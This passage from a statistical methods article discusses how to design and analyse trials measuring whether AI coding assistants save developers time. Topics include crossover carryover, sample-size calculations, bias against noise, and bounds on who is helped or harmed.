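In 1965, the statistician James Grizzle proposed a two-stage procedure that tests for carryover before choosing the analysis. In the first stage, the researcher adds up each participant's two times and compares the totals between orders. In the example, the totals are 80 + 96 = 176 minutes for order AB and 100 + 70 = 170 for order BA. Everyone does one task with AI and one without, so the effect of AI contributes equally to both totals, as does shared practice. The remaining 6-minute difference is the differential carryover. In the second stage, the researcher uses both periods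 if the difference in totals is not statistically significant. If it is significant, the researcher discards the second period and analyses the first as a between-subjects trial.

Ho and Min suggest comparing the effect in period 1 with the effect in period 2 as a rough check. This uses the same information, since the two effects, −26 and −20, also differ by 6. Ho and Min warn that the effects can differ by chance without carryover, and can agree when two errors offset each other.

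The test has very little power. Suppose there are 20 developers in each order, task times have a standard deviation of 30 minutes, and the within-person correlation (how strongly one person's times on two tasks go together) is 0.6. The standard errors are then:

| Estimate | Standard error (minutes) |
|---|---|
| Effect of AI, both periods | 4.2 |
| Effect of AI, first period only | 9.5 |
| Differential carryover | 17.0 |

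The crossover gives a precise estimate of the effect of AI because subtracting one of a developer's times from the other removes most of the influence of that developer's general speed. The carryover test adds the two times, which doubles the differences in general speed between developers. With a standard error of 17 minutes, the test has about a 6% chance of detecting a 6-minute differential carryover, barely above the 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. Raising the chance to 80% would take about 2,500 developers. A comparison using only the first period needs about 70 developers for an 80% chance of detecting the 20-minute effect of AI.

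Liu and Zhang show that this is a general problem. The carryover test is less powerful than a test of the treatment effect using only the first period, whenever the differential carryover is no larger than the treatment effect and people's results in the two periods are not negatively correlated. A trial large enough for a trustworthy carryover test could therefore have tested the treatment with the first period alone.

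Senn's *The controversy over the AB/BA design* compares the carryover test to medical screening. Before screening for a disease, a doctor should ask how common it is, how many cases the test catches and how many healthy people it flags. Suppose a planner thinks there is a 50% chance that the trial has a 6-minute differential carryover and a 50% chance that it has none. With 40 developers, a significant result should raise the probability of carryover from 50% to only 56%, and a non-significant result should lower it from 50% by less than half a percentage point.

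### Why the test makes the analysis worse

In 1989, the statistician Peter Freeman showed that acting on the occasional positive result from a weak carryover test distorts the study's findings even when there is no differential carryover.

Suppose practice saves everyone 10 minutes, but by chance the developers in order AB are slower and need 18 minutes more than the others on every task. They take 98 minutes with AI and then 108 without it, while the developers in order BA take 100 without AI and then 70 with it. The totals, 206 and 170, differ by 36 minutes, which is just enough to be statistically significant, so the researcher concludes that there is carryover and keeps only the first period. In that period, AI appears to save only 2 minutes (98 against 100). In the second period it appears to save 38 (70 against 108), so averaging the two periods would have given the correct answer of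 20 minutes.

This problem is built in, because badly matched groups cause the false positives, and the researcher responds to a positive result by relying on the comparison that bad matching distorts most. If the slower developers had been in order BA, the first period would have made AI look nearly twice as helpful as it is.

When differential carryover exists, the weak test usually misses it and the researcher uses both periods anyway. Liu and Zhang used figures from a survey experiment with 453 respondents to calculate how often a 95% confidence interval from the two-stage procedure would contain the true effect. It would do so 92.4% of the time with no differential carryover, but only 43.3% of the time with a differential carryover of 0.19 points on a three-point scale. The test would often miss carryover of that size, even though such carryover shifts the estimate well away from the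 truth.

Senn (2022) complains in *Viewpoint* that researchers were still using the procedure more than 30 years after Freeman's paper. In *The Effect of Noise on Software Engineers' Performance*, Romano, Scanniello and colleagues (2018) used it to analyze a crossover in which 42 students fixed bugs in one program in a noisy room and in another program in a quiet one, with a 30-minute break between the two. The carryover test was significant (p = 0.036), so the researchers dropped the second period. In the first period, students scored 0.31 out of 1 with noise and 0.48 without, a difference that was also statistically significant.

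Noise may well make bugs harder to fix, but both results could also have occurred just because the group that started in the noisy room happened to include more of the weaker programmers. The second period, when those students moved to the quiet room, would have helped distinguish the two explanations.

### Several explanations for the same averages

A statistically significant test result would not show that carryover had occurred, even in a very large trial. The four averages in the example (80, 96, 100 and 70 minutes) could arise because AI users miss out on practice, but they also fit at least two other explanations.

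| Explanation | Effect of AI | Practice |
|---|---|---|
| People who start with AI practise less | −20 on both tasks | Saves 10 minutes after unaided work, 4 after AI |
| AI helps more on the second task | −20, then −26 | Saves 4 minutes for everyone |
| Order AB has slower people, by 3 minutes per task | −23 on both tasks | Saves 7 minutes for everyone |

If AI helps more on the second task, perhaps because that task suits it better, −23 is the correct average over the two tasks. A researcher who discarded the second period would miss the larger saving. If the people assigned to order AB are slower, −23 is also correct, and the estimate from the first period alone is misleading.

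The crossover gives four averages, and the researcher needs three of them to estimate the general level of the times, the change between periods and the effect of AI. That leaves one number, the 6-minute difference, and any of the other explanations could account for it. A larger sample makes a chance difference between the groups less likely, but it can't separate carryover from an effect of AI that changes over time. In their formal proofs, Liu and Zhang define differential carryover as the effect in period 2 minus the effect in period 1, so their definition covers both.

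Randomising which task comes first would account for the possibility that one task suits AI better, but not for an assistant that improves between periods or developers who get more out of AI once they know the codebase. Separating these two effects from carryover requires extra groups that work with AI in both periods or in neither.

### Adding carryover to the model

Researchers sometimes add a carryover term to their statistical model instead of running a separate test. In an AB/BA crossover, a model with terms for AI, period and differential carryover estimates the effect of AI from the first period alone, as the difference 80 − 100. Liu and Zhang prove this for the two regression models researchers use most often. The researcher avoids the distortion that Freeman described, but loses the precision that was the reason for running a crossover.

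A carryover term is more useful in designs with more periods or orders, but only if it has the right form. *CrossCarry* (Cruz, Melo and Martinez, 2023) distinguishes simple carryover, which is the same whatever condition comes next, from complex carryover, which depends on the next condition. It cites work from drug research in which assuming simple carryover could make the estimates worse. Carryover from AI is probably complex, because a developer used to asking for whole solutions may be slower on an unaided task but faster on another task with AI.

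### When researchers can rule carryover out

Senn objects to testing for carryover, not to crossover designs. In *The AB/BA crossover*, he concludes that any sensible analysis of the design depends on assumptions about carryover, and that researchers should therefore pay particular attention to the washout. He also rejects the idea that baseline measurements can solve the problem. Researchers can use both periods without testing if they have good reason to believe that the effect of the first condition has worn off, but without such a reason, no analysis can make the trial reliable.

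In a small trial, the assumption does not have to be exactly true. In the example with 40 developers, the estimate from both periods has a bias of 3 minutes and a standard error of 4.2 minutes, which combine to a typical error of about 5 minutes. The estimate from the first period alone has no bias, but its typical error is 9.5 minutes. Using both periods is more accurate unless the differential carryover exceeds 17 minutes. With 400 developers, that limit falls to about 5 minutes because random error is much smaller. Tolerating a little carryover is therefore easiest to justify when participants are scarce. The confidence interval will still understate the likely error, because it reflects only random error.

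Researchers have to judge carryover from what they know about the tasks, such as whether the tasks are familiar and whether they share a codebase. Few software engineering researchers explain this judgement. Of the 67 experiments in the review by Frattini and colleagues, two modelled carryover, six tested for it separately, and another 17 mentioned it as a limitation. The remaining 42 either ignored it or said that the design made it negligible. Only three experiments had a washout period, which lasted 30 minutes in one, a day in another, and an unreported time in the third. The reviewers expect practice to be worse in other papers, because they included only papers that cited a guide to analysing crossover experiments.

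Modelling carryover in an AB/BA design means relying on the first period. With a median of 21 participants per experiment, researchers could have learned little from that period alone in most of these trials, which makes the 3% figure less damning. It is more worrying that so many researchers treated counterbalancing as a complete solution.

### The dispute in survey research

Political scientists have been debating the same trade-off with much larger samples. In 2021, Scott Clifford, Geoffrey Sheagley and Spencer Piston recommended measuring each survey respondent more than once, because repeated measurement makes estimates more precise and did not seem to change the effects in their experiments. Liu and Zhang report that over the next four years, 83 peer-reviewed studies cited this advice to justify such a design, and that 33 of them were within-subject.

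An experiment by Clifford and colleagues shows why the advice is attractive. Respondents said whether they supported government spending on "welfare" and on "assistance to the poor", in random order, on a three-point scale. In their reanalysis, Liu and Zhang estimated that the word "welfare" lowered support by 0.289 points from the first answers alone and by 0.278 from both answers. Adding the second answers cut the standard error from 0.070 to 0.033. Matching that precision with first answers alone would have required more than four times as many respondents.

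Liu and Zhang then added an artificial carryover effect to the data by subtracting 0.20 points from the second answer of everyone who had seen "welfare" first and leaving the other order unchanged. This shrank the combined estimate by more than a third, from −0.278 to about −0.18, yet the carryover test was still not significant. In a study of this size, the test has an 80% chance of detecting differential carryover only if it is at least 0.34 points, which is larger than the effect of the wording.

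There is also evidence of distortion. In 2026, Diana Jordan, Trent Ollerenshaw and Andrew Trexler ran much larger experiments and found that repeated measurement made estimated effects about 20% smaller. Ho and Min point to another experiment by Clifford and colleagues, in which respondents learned that foreign aid makes up less than 1% of the US federal budget. The estimated effect of this fact differed substantially depending on whether the researchers had already asked people their opinion on aid. People may have wanted to stay consistent with their first answer, though neither result proves that.

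Ho and Min conclude that researchers should generally avoid crossovers for estimating average effects and use them only when recruitment is difficult. Liu and Zhang still recommend within-subject designs, but they advise researchers to drop the carryover test, explain why they expect carryover to be about equal in the two orders, and report how large a difference in carryover would overturn the result.

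In the example with 40 developers, the estimate is −23 minutes with a standard error of 4.2. Removing a differential carryover of *d* minutes shifts the estimate by *d*/2, so the 95% confidence interval would include zero only if *d* reached about 29 minutes and the carryover had exaggerated the time AI saves. Developers who started with AI would have to gain about 29 minutes less from the first task than those who started without it. A planner who finds that implausible can still conclude that AI saves time.

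Liu and Zhang did the same calculation for eight published papers. On average, differential carryover would have had to be 1.17 times the estimated effect to remove statistical significance. The differential carryover they estimated from the data averaged 0.35 times the effect, and some of that is probably noise.

These results are reassuring about whether an effect exists, but less so about its size. A differential carryover of 0.35 times the estimate biases the estimate by about 18%, which matters to a company deciding whether an AI tool is worth its price. Survey experiments are also a favourable case, since answering a question about welfare takes seconds and teaches the respondent little. An hour of programming can teach a lot, and the effect of AI on time may be small. In Shen and Tamkin's trial with the unfamiliar Python library, developers finished about two minutes sooner with AI.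 In a crossover, a differential carryover of four minutes would double the estimated saving or reduce it to zero, depending on its direction.

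## How many more participants a between-subjects trial needs

A between-subjects trial avoids carryover but needs a larger sample. People differ a lot in how fast they work, and when each person works in only one condition, those differences add noise to the comparison between conditions.

### Where the extra participants come from

Suppose N people take part, half of them in each arm, and everyone does one task. Let σ be the standard deviation of their log times. The average log time in one arm then has a variance of σ² divided by N/2, which is 2σ²/N. The estimated effect is the difference between two such averages, and the variances of independent averages add up even when the researcher subtracts one from the other:

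variance between subjects = 2σ²/N + 2σ²/N = 4σ²/N

In a crossover, the same N people each do two tasks, and the researcher subtracts one log time from the other for each person. If ρ is the within-person correlation, each of these differences has a variance of σ² + σ² − 2ρσ², or 2σ²(1 − ρ). Averaging over N people divides this by N:

variance in a crossover = 2σ²(1 − ρ)/N

This variance falls as the correlation rises. Correcting for a period effect doesn't change the variance if both orders have the same number of participants.

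Dividing one variance by the other shows that a between-subjects trial needs 2/(1 − ρ) times as many people as a crossover to be equally precise. The 2 arises because a crossover records two task times per person, and the 1/(1 − ρ) comes from comparing people with themselves. The ratio is 4 when ρ is 0.5 and 8 when ρ is 0.75. Even if ρ were 0, meaning that a person's speed on one task didn't predict their speed on the next, a crossover would need only half as many people.

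### How high the correlation is

List writes that a between-subjects design can need four to eight times as many participants as a within-subject design. The figure comes from Bellemare, Bissonnette and Kröger (2014), in *Statistical Power of Within and Between-Subjects Designs in Economic Experiments*, who simulated experiments on whether workers produce more after a gift from their employer. They based the amount of variation in the simulations on data from 19 data-entry workers and 18 tree planters. In their low-noise scenario, lasting differences between workers had a variance of 0.045 and period-to-period changes had a variance of 0.02, so the within-person correlation was 0.045/0.065, or about 0.69.

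With two periods, detecting a log difference of 0.1 required 182 people between subjects and 30 within subjects, a ratio of about six. The formula predicts 6.5 for one task per condition. The simulated between-subjects workers worked two periods in the same condition, which lowers the prediction to 5.5. The ends of the fourfold-to-eightfold range are less reliable because Bellemare and colleagues did not report exact sample sizes below 20. The eightfold figure comes from a six-period design, which required 162 people between subjects and "fewer than 20" within subjects. The formula predicts a ratio of over 14 for that design.

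In List's simulation with the same variances, the between-subjects design needed up to four times as many people to detect an effect of 0.05. He adds that within-subject designs have a bigger advantage when effects are small. Smaller effects do increase the number of people saved, but they don't change the ratio in the formula.

Software engineering experiments suggest a lower ratio. In *The Importance of the Correlation in Crossover Experiments*, Kitchenham, Madeyski and colleagues (2022) calculated the correlation in 35 crossovers with 930 participants and found an average between 0.2 and 0.3, which means a between-subjects trial would need only 2.5 to 2.9 times as many people. The result surprised them because project managers usually assume that developers differ widely and lastingly in skill. They suggest that the participants may have been too alike, the tasks too simple for skill to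 matter, or the training too short. Most of the experiments were their own, and the outcomes were not limited to time, so professional developers doing realistic tasks could well show a higher correlation.

AI itself could lower the correlation. If an assistant mainly speeds up slow developers, a developer's time with AI predicts their time without it less well.

A small pilot won't give a reliable estimate of the correlation ρ. When Kitchenham and colleagues simulated samples of ten people with a true correlation of 0.25, nearly a quarter of the samples had a negative correlation. A planner should therefore calculate the sample size for several plausible values of ρ.

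### A worked example

Suppose a planner wants to detect a 20% cut in time, which is −0.223 on the log scale, and the standard deviation of log time is 0.6. If a typical developer needs 100 minutes for the task, about two-thirds of developers would take between 55 and 182 minutes. This spread is wider than in the earlier example, which used minutes instead of log time and where about 70 developers were enough.

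The planner wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the 5% level if the effect is real. For that, the effect must be 2.80 times its standard error (1.96 for the significance level plus 0.84 for the power). Setting the standard error to 0.223/2.80 and solving for N gives:

between subjects: N = 4 × 0.6² × (2.80/0.223)² ≈ 227

crossover with ρ = 0.6: N = 2 × 0.6² × (1 − 0.6) × (2.80/0.223)² ≈ 46

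The between-subjects figure stays at 227 whatever the correlation, but the crossover figure changes a great deal:

| Within-person correlation | People in a crossover | People between subjects | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 114 | 227 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 86 | 227 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 57 | 227 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 46 | 227 | 5 |
| 0.75 | 29 | 227 | 8 |

The required sample size depends even more on the size of the effect. Detecting a 10% cut would take about 1,020 people in a between-subjects trial and 204 in a crossover with ρ = 0.6, while detecting a 50% cut would take only 24 people between subjects. A trial with 80% power can still give an imprecise estimate. If the trial with 227 people estimated a saving of exactly 20%, its 95% confidence interval would run from 6% to 32%, which might be too wide for a manager to decide whether to buy the tool.

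### What a second task can save

A between-subjects trial can recover some of the lost precision with a baseline task, which everyone does under the same condition before random assignment. If baseline times correlate 0.6 with the outcome, adjusting for them removes 0.6², or 36%, of the outcome's variance, which reduces the required sample from 227 to about 145.

The planner could instead have everyone do two tasks in their assigned condition and average the times. Averaging reduces the random variation from individual tasks but not the differences between people, so with ρ = 0.6 the trial would still need about 182 people. In simulations by Bellemare and colleagues, going from two periods to six likewise cut the between-subjects sample only from 182 to 162. With a low correlation, the design with two outcome tasks needs fewer people than the baseline design instead of more, because a baseline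 task is then a poor predictor of a person's speed. At ρ = 0.25, the baseline design needs about 213 people and the design with two outcome tasks about 142.

Fewer people does not always mean a lower bill. Suppose recruiting and training a developer costs $100 and each task costs $150 in pay and supervision:

| Design (ρ = 0.6) | People | Tasks per person | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between subjects | 227 | 1 | $56,750 |
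| Between subjects with baseline task | 145 | 2 | $58,000 |
| Crossover | 46 | 2 | $18,400 |

Here the baseline task reduces the number of participants needed by 82 but doesn't save money. It would save money if developers were harder to recruit, or if a shorter baseline task predicted their speed nearly as well. The crossover needs a fifth as many participants as the simple between-subjects trial but costs about a third as much.

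### A stricter threshold

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a significance threshold of 0.5% instead of 5% for new claims about the effects of AI, because early false positives could set bad precedents in a young field. In the worked example, this would raise the between-subjects sample from 227 to about 385 and the crossover sample from 46 to 77. It also recommends assuming an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when there are no earlier results to use. The effect in the worked example is in this range (0.223/0.6 = 0.37). At the 0.5% threshold, a between-subjects trial needs about 330 people to detect an effect of 0.4 standard deviations and about 590 to detect an effect of 0.3.

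The increase of 70% is the same for any between-subjects trial with 80% power and a two-sided test. *Statistical significance*, an article about research on medical images, cites the same figure as a reason to keep the 5% threshold. It argues that a stricter threshold would make trials larger, more expensive and less feasible without guaranteeing better research. For an AI trial, the right threshold probably depends on the decision at stake. A false positive matters less to a company testing a cheap tool that it can cancel next month than to a government basing policy on one trial.

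### Two early trials

Two early between-subjects trials show how much uncertainty remains with about 100 participants. Both tested coding tools that newer assistants have surpassed, so their estimates are now mainly of historical interest.

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reports a 2022 trial of GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested code as a developer typed. Three of the four researchers worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft. The team hired 95 freelance programmers to write a simple web server in JavaScript and paid them between $20 and $160, depending on their speed. It randomly assigned 45 programmers to the AI arm and 50 to the no-AI arm, and 35 in each arm finished both the task and the survey.

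The programmers who finished averaged 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 without it, so the AI arm was 56% faster. The 95% confidence interval for the speedup ran from 21% to 89%, so a task that took 161 minutes without Copilot might take anywhere from 18 to 127 minutes with it. The trial gave good evidence that Copilot sped up this task but did not measure the speedup precisely. All four programmers who took more than 300 minutes were in the no-AI arm, though excluding them did not overturn the result.

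Planners should recruit more people than the formula gives, to allow for dropouts like the 25 people who did not finish. At the same dropout rate, getting 227 completed tasks would require about 308 recruits. The extra recruits would not correct any bias caused by who drops out.

A planner who assumed a true saving of 56% would conclude that 17 people were enough for the next trial. If the true saving were 20%, a trial that size would have only about a 12% chance of detecting it.

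*How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with 96 Google software engineers, 48 in each arm. The task was to add a logging service to an existing set of ten files. The AI arm could use three of Google's own tools, which completed code, adjusted pasted code and wrote code from plain instructions. Engineers with AI took 96 minutes on average, and those without it took 114 minutes.

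The main estimate, adjusted for differences between the engineers, was −0.24 on the log scale, or 21% less time. Its 95% confidence interval ran from −0.51 to 0.03, or from 40% less time to 3% more. A true saving of 30% would fit both trials' intervals, so their results are more consistent than the headline figures suggest. The true effects may still have differed, because the trials had different participants, tasks and tools.

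Part of the difficulty at Google was that the two arms differed by chance in how much participants coded. In the AI arm, 44% said they coded at least five hours a day, compared with 28% in the no-AI arm, and people who coded more were faster on the task. A simple comparison of log times was statistically significant (p = 0.038), but the adjusted estimate was not (p = 0.086).

The adjustment made the arms more comparable but did not make the estimate much more precise. Hours of coding, seniority, frequency of AI use and the AI tools themselves explained only about 10% of the variation in log time. A baseline task with a correlation of 0.6 would explain 36%, so survey questions about experience are a poor substitute for timing people on one.

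In the trial by Paradis and colleagues, the standard deviation of log time was 0.69. With that much variation, its 96 engineers gave 80% power only for a cut in task time of about a third or more. Detecting a 20% cut would have taken about 300 engineers, though Paradis and colleagues considered their trial large enough for its main question. If the same 96 had each done a second task in a crossover, with ρ = 0.6 and no carryover, an estimated cut of 21% would have had an interval from about 11% to 30%.

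### Bias against noise

That narrower interval is attractive, but differential carryover can bias a crossover. Mean squared error puts bias and noise on one scale. It is the average squared distance between the estimate and the truth, and it equals the variance plus the square of the bias. If *b* is the crossover's bias and the between-subjects trial has none, the crossover has the larger mean squared error when:

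*b*² + 2σ²(1 − ρ)/N > 4σ²/N

Rearranging gives *b* > √(2σ²(1 + ρ)/N). The limits of 17 and 5 minutes in the previous section come from this calculation. They are twice the bias because they are limits on differential carryover.

With σ = 0.6, ρ = 0.6 and 46 people, the crossover has a lower mean squared error than the between-subjects trial unless its bias exceeds 0.158. A bias that large would turn a true saving of 20% into an average estimate of 32% or 6%, depending on its direction. With 1,000 people the limit drops to 0.034, a bias that would turn the same 20% into 23% or 17%.

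These limits are for equal numbers of people in both designs, which favours the crossover because each of its participants does twice as much work. If the between-subjects trial could recruit 92 people for the same 92 tasks, the limit at 46 crossover participants would fall from 0.158 to 0.097.

Researchers with few participants are drawn to crossovers because they are more likely to detect an effect. With 46 people, a between-subjects trial has a 24% chance of detecting a 20% saving. The estimated saving would have to be at least 29% to be significant, so a significant published result would exaggerate the benefit. A crossover with the same people has an 80% chance of detecting the 20% saving if it is unbiased, and would have to be badly biased to do worse overall.

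Medical researchers are also tempted to use crossover trials when participants are scarce. *Design issues in crossover trials involving patients with Parkinson's disease* recommends the design partly because patients are hard to recruit and are more willing to join if everyone will get the treatment. Yet a quarter of the crossover trials it reviewed had no washout period to limit carryover. A shortage of participants is a good reason to want a crossover, but it doesn't reduce carryover.

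Suppose carryover biases the crossover by 0.05 at every sample size, enough to turn a 20% saving into 24%. The typical error below is the square root of the mean squared error, on the log scale:

| People in each design | Typical error, between subjects | Typical error, crossover | Share of crossover 95% intervals that contain the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | 0.177 | 0.094 | 90% |
| 227 | 0.080 | 0.061 | 71% |
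| 1,000 | 0.038 | 0.053 | 16% |

The crossover's typical error barely falls between 227 and 1,000 people, because most of the remaining error is bias. Its confidence interval still narrows, so it contains the true effect less often as the sample grows. If AI had no effect, a crossover with 1,000 people would still produce a statistically significant result 84% of the time. The stricter 0.5% threshold would lower that only to about 56%, because it guards against chance findings, not bias.

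A biased crossover can therefore mislead readers more than a noisy trial with the same mean squared error. With ρ = 0.6, the two designs always have equal mean squared error when the crossover's bias is twice its standard error. At that point, only about 48% of the crossover's 95% intervals contain the true effect, compared with 95% of the between-subjects intervals. Readers can tell from a between-subjects interval of 40% faster to 3% slower that the question is still open, but they can't tell that a crossover interval of 22% to 26% faster misses a true effect of 20%.

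Simulated drug trials show the same pattern. Blackston, Chapple and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of Aggregated N-of-1 Trials with Parallel and Crossover Randomized Controlled Trials*, simulated trials in which some of a treatment's benefit carried over after patients switched to a placebo. When the carryover was 0.15 and the treatment effect was 0.25, the between-subjects trial had more power than the crossover once the sample was large enough. When the treatment had no effect but the carryover remained, the crossover produced false positives in 15% to 17% of trials, about three times the intended 5%.

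A planner can also use the formula to find the sample size above which the between-subjects trial is more accurate. With σ and ρ both at 0.6, that size is about 115 people for a suspected bias of 0.10, 460 for 0.05, and 2,880 for 0.02.

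## What stays unknown about who gains and who loses

With enough participants, a between-subjects trial can measure the average effect of AI as precisely as needed. But no number of participants will show how many people AI speeds up and how many it slows down, because each person is timed either with AI or without it. The trial gives the spread of times in each arm, but not how any one person's time would differ between them.

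The four developers in the first example needed 60, 80, 110 and 150 minutes without AI, and 50, 60, 90 and 120 with it. Suppose a very large trial found exactly these times in its two arms, each equally common. Here are two of the ways they could pair up within people:

| Without AI | With AI, if people keep their order | Effect | With AI, if the order reverses | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50 | −10 | 120 | +60 |
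| 80 | 60 | −20 | 90 | +10 |
| 110 | 90 | −20 | 60 | −50 |
| 150 | 120 | −30 | 50 | −100 |
| Mean 100 | Mean 80 | −20 | Mean 80 | −20 |

The trial would produce the same results under both pairings, even though everyone gains in the first and AI slows half the developers down in the second, one of them by an hour.

If Y1 is a person's time with AI and Y0 is their time without it, the variance of the effect is:

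Var(effect) = Var(Y1) + Var(Y0) − 2Cov(Y1, Y0)

The two arms give the first two terms, 750 and 1,150. The covariance measures how far people who are slow without AI are also slow with it, and List points out that researchers never observe it in a between-subjects experiment. In the first pairing it is 925, so the variance of the effect is 50 and the standard deviation is 7 minutes. In the second it is −875, and the standard deviation is 60 minutes. These pairings are the two extremes, so the trial shows only that the standard deviation is between 7 and 60 minutes.

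Statisticians call the way the two times pair up across people their joint distribution. *Bounds on Distributional Treatment Effect Parameters using Panel Data* (2020) explains that some researchers supply this missing information by assuming people keep their rank, so that the fastest person without AI is also the fastest with it, which gives the first pairing. The assumption would fail if an assistant sometimes led fast developers to spend time on an approach that didn't work, and researchers can't check it with a between-subjects trial.

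### Limits on the share helped and harmed

The two arms do rule some possibilities out. Suppose 50% of participants finish a task within an hour without AI and 70% finish within an hour with it. Count a person as helped if they would meet the hour only with AI, and as harmed if they would meet it only without AI. Some people would meet it both ways, so:

helped + both = 70%

harmed + both = 50%

Subtracting one line from the other gives helped − harmed = 20%. The share harmed can't be below zero, so the share helped is at least 20%. The share helped is at most 50%, because everyone who is helped would miss the hour without AI, and only 50% of people would. The share harmed is between 0 and 30%, because everyone who is harmed would miss the hour with AI, and only 30% of people would.

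| | Helped | Harmed | Meet the hour both ways | Miss it both ways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least harm | 20% | 0% | 50% | 30% |
| The two outcomes are unrelated | 35% | 15% | 35% | 15% |
| Most harm | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0% |

In *What's the Harm?*, Kallus (2022) proves that these limits are the tightest possible when the researcher knows nothing else about the participants. If p0 is the share who succeed without AI and p1 the share who succeed with it, the share harmed is at least p0 − p1 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of p0 and 1 − p1. Adding participants makes the estimates of the limits more precise but doesn't bring the limits closer together. With 227 people, the upper limit of 30% would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 22% to 38%.

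Information about participants can narrow these limits. Suppose everyone first does a baseline task, and the researcher uses the results to split them into a fast half and a slow half. In the fast half, 90% finish within the hour without AI and 80% with it. In the slow half, 10% finish within the hour without AI and 60% with it. The overall figures are still 50% and 70%, but the share harmed is now between 10% and 20% in the fast half and between 0% and 10% in the slow half. Across both halves, the share is between 5% and 15%, so the researcher can conclude that AI harms some people, which the overall figures alone could not show.

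The limits are much wider if any change in time counts, not just finishing within the hour. *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables* (2024) gives the best possible limits for such outcomes, correcting an earlier version. In the worked example from the previous section, AI cuts the typical time from 100 minutes to 80, and the standard deviation of log time is 0.6. If log times follow a bell curve, 57.4% of people finish within 89 minutes with AI and 42.6% without it. At least 15% of people must therefore be faster with AI, and no other cut-off gives a higher minimum. The other 85% could all be slightly slower, but only if the 15% went from among the slowest to among the fastest, which is hard to believe. If people instead keep their rank, the same two sets of times mean that AI saves everyone exactly 20%, so choosing between these accounts requires an assumption about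 which time with AI belongs to the same person as which time without it.

### What a second measurement adds

List's six sports-card dealers show what a researcher gains by observing both prices from each dealer:

| Dealer | First customer | Price to man | Price to woman | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Woman | $105 | $125 | $20 |
| 2 | Man | $95 | $120 | $25 |
| 3 | Woman | $120 | $115 | −$5 |
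| 4 | Woman | $100 | $100 | $0 |
| 5 | Man | $110 | $130 | $20 |
| 6 | Man | $130 | $130 | $0 |

The first quotes alone give three prices for women and three for men, so they can't show how many dealers charged women more. The paired quotes show that three of the six dealers did, by $20 or $25, and which three. List could then look for an explanation, and he found that the dealers who discriminated believed men and women differed in how much they would pay.

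List's claim that a within-subject design recovers the full joint distribution of outcomes is true only if a dealer would quote the same customer the same price every time. Dealer 3 may favour women slightly, or may just have felt like closing a sale when the woman came by. A single pair of prices can't distinguish these explanations, and List's assumption of temporal stability, read strictly, rules out the second by definition. His own power simulation is more realistic because it adds random noise in each period. The measured differences would therefore vary from person to person even though the simulation gives everyone the same effect.

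Task times have a lot of this noise. If AI cut everyone's time by exactly 20%, and task times had the standard deviation of 0.6 and within-person correlation of 0.6 used in the previous section, the measured differences in a crossover with one task per condition would average −0.223 on the log scale, with a standard deviation of 0.54. About a third of participants would seem slower with AI, and nearly one in five would seem to save more than half their time. Because the true effect is the same for everyone, sorting participants into winners and losers by these differences would reflect only chance.

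Konigorski, Ried‐Larsen and Schmid (2026), in *Digital N‐of‐1 trials and their application in experimental physiology*, say that a two-period crossover cannot estimate individual effects, and that people who seem to respond to a treatment in one crossover often don't in the next. Senn (2014), in *Mastering variation*, illustrates the problem with a thought experiment in which patients with high blood pressure go through the same crossover twice. The results of the first crossover look identical whether or not a patient's first result predicts the second.

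A crossover with one task per condition still gives more information about how AI's effect varies between people than two separate groups do. Each person's measured difference between conditions combines the true effect of AI on that person with noise. If the noise is independent of the true effects, those effects can't vary more than the measured differences do. So if everyone's difference is close to the average, AI has much the same effect on everyone.

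### Several tasks per person

Repeating both conditions with the same person separates the effect on that person from the noise. Senn (2024), in *The analysis of continuous data from n-of-1 trials using paired cycles*, analyzes simulated results for 12 asthma patients. Most completed three cycles, taking treatments A and B once in each. The outcome was how much air they could breathe out in one second.

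In the first cycle, four of the 12 patients did better on A, but every patient's average over all their cycles was better on B. One of the four did 147 mL worse on B in the first cycle and 209 mL better on it in the third.

The data give no sign that B helps some patients more than others, even though the patients' averages ranged from 50 to 348 mL in favour of B. A patient's result varied from cycle to cycle with a standard deviation of 158 mL, so an average over three cycles has a standard error of 158/√3, or 91 mL. Noise alone would give the 12 averages a variance of about 10,000, and their actual variance was 9,895.

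An AI trial can do the same by giving each developer several tasks with AI and several without. In the example with a 0.6 correlation, seven tasks per condition would reduce the standard error of one developer's effect from 0.54 to 0.20. That is still large enough that a developer with a measured saving of 20% would have a 95% interval from 46% faster to 19% slower. Reducing the standard error to 0.10 would take about 29 tasks per condition.

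Analysts usually fit all the developers together, in what statisticians call a mixed model. Araujo, Julious and Senn (2016), in *Understanding Variation in Sets of N-of-1 Trials*, show that inferences about individual patients need such a model. The version with random slopes is:

log time = *a*ᵢ + (δ + *d*ᵢ) × AI + noise

AI is 1 for tasks with AI and 0 for tasks without it. For developer *i*, *a*ᵢ is the usual log time without AI, δ is the average effect over all developers, and *d*ᵢ is how far that developer's effect is from the average. The model treats the *d*ᵢ as draws from a bell curve centred on zero and estimates the curve's width. A width of zero would mean AI has the same effect on everyone.

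The model then estimates each developer's effect by combining their own tasks with everyone else's. Suppose the average saving is 20%, the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.15 on the log scale, and one developer's seven tasks per condition suggest a saving of 45%. The model would estimate about 30%, counting much of the excess as luck. In this example, AI slows about 7% of developers. A crossover with one task per condition would make 34% look slower with AI, and would do so even if AI slowed nobody.

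Random-slope models need enough people to estimate how much the effect varies from person to person. Konigorski and colleagues advise extreme care with fewer than ten and suggest avoiding such models with fewer than five, though that advice comes from experience combining clinical trials. They also warn that measuring someone repeatedly during one stretch of a treatment does not replace switching back and forth between treatments. If a developer does seven tasks with AI one week and seven without it the next, one bad week could explain the difference.

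But more switching creates more chances for carryover. *Response heterogeneity*, which covers psychiatry and chronic pain, notes that trials with repeated crossovers are rare because they are long and expensive, and that they assume each treatment wears off completely. That assumption is doubtful for unfamiliar work because AI has lasting effects on what people learn.

### A reanalysis of METR's data

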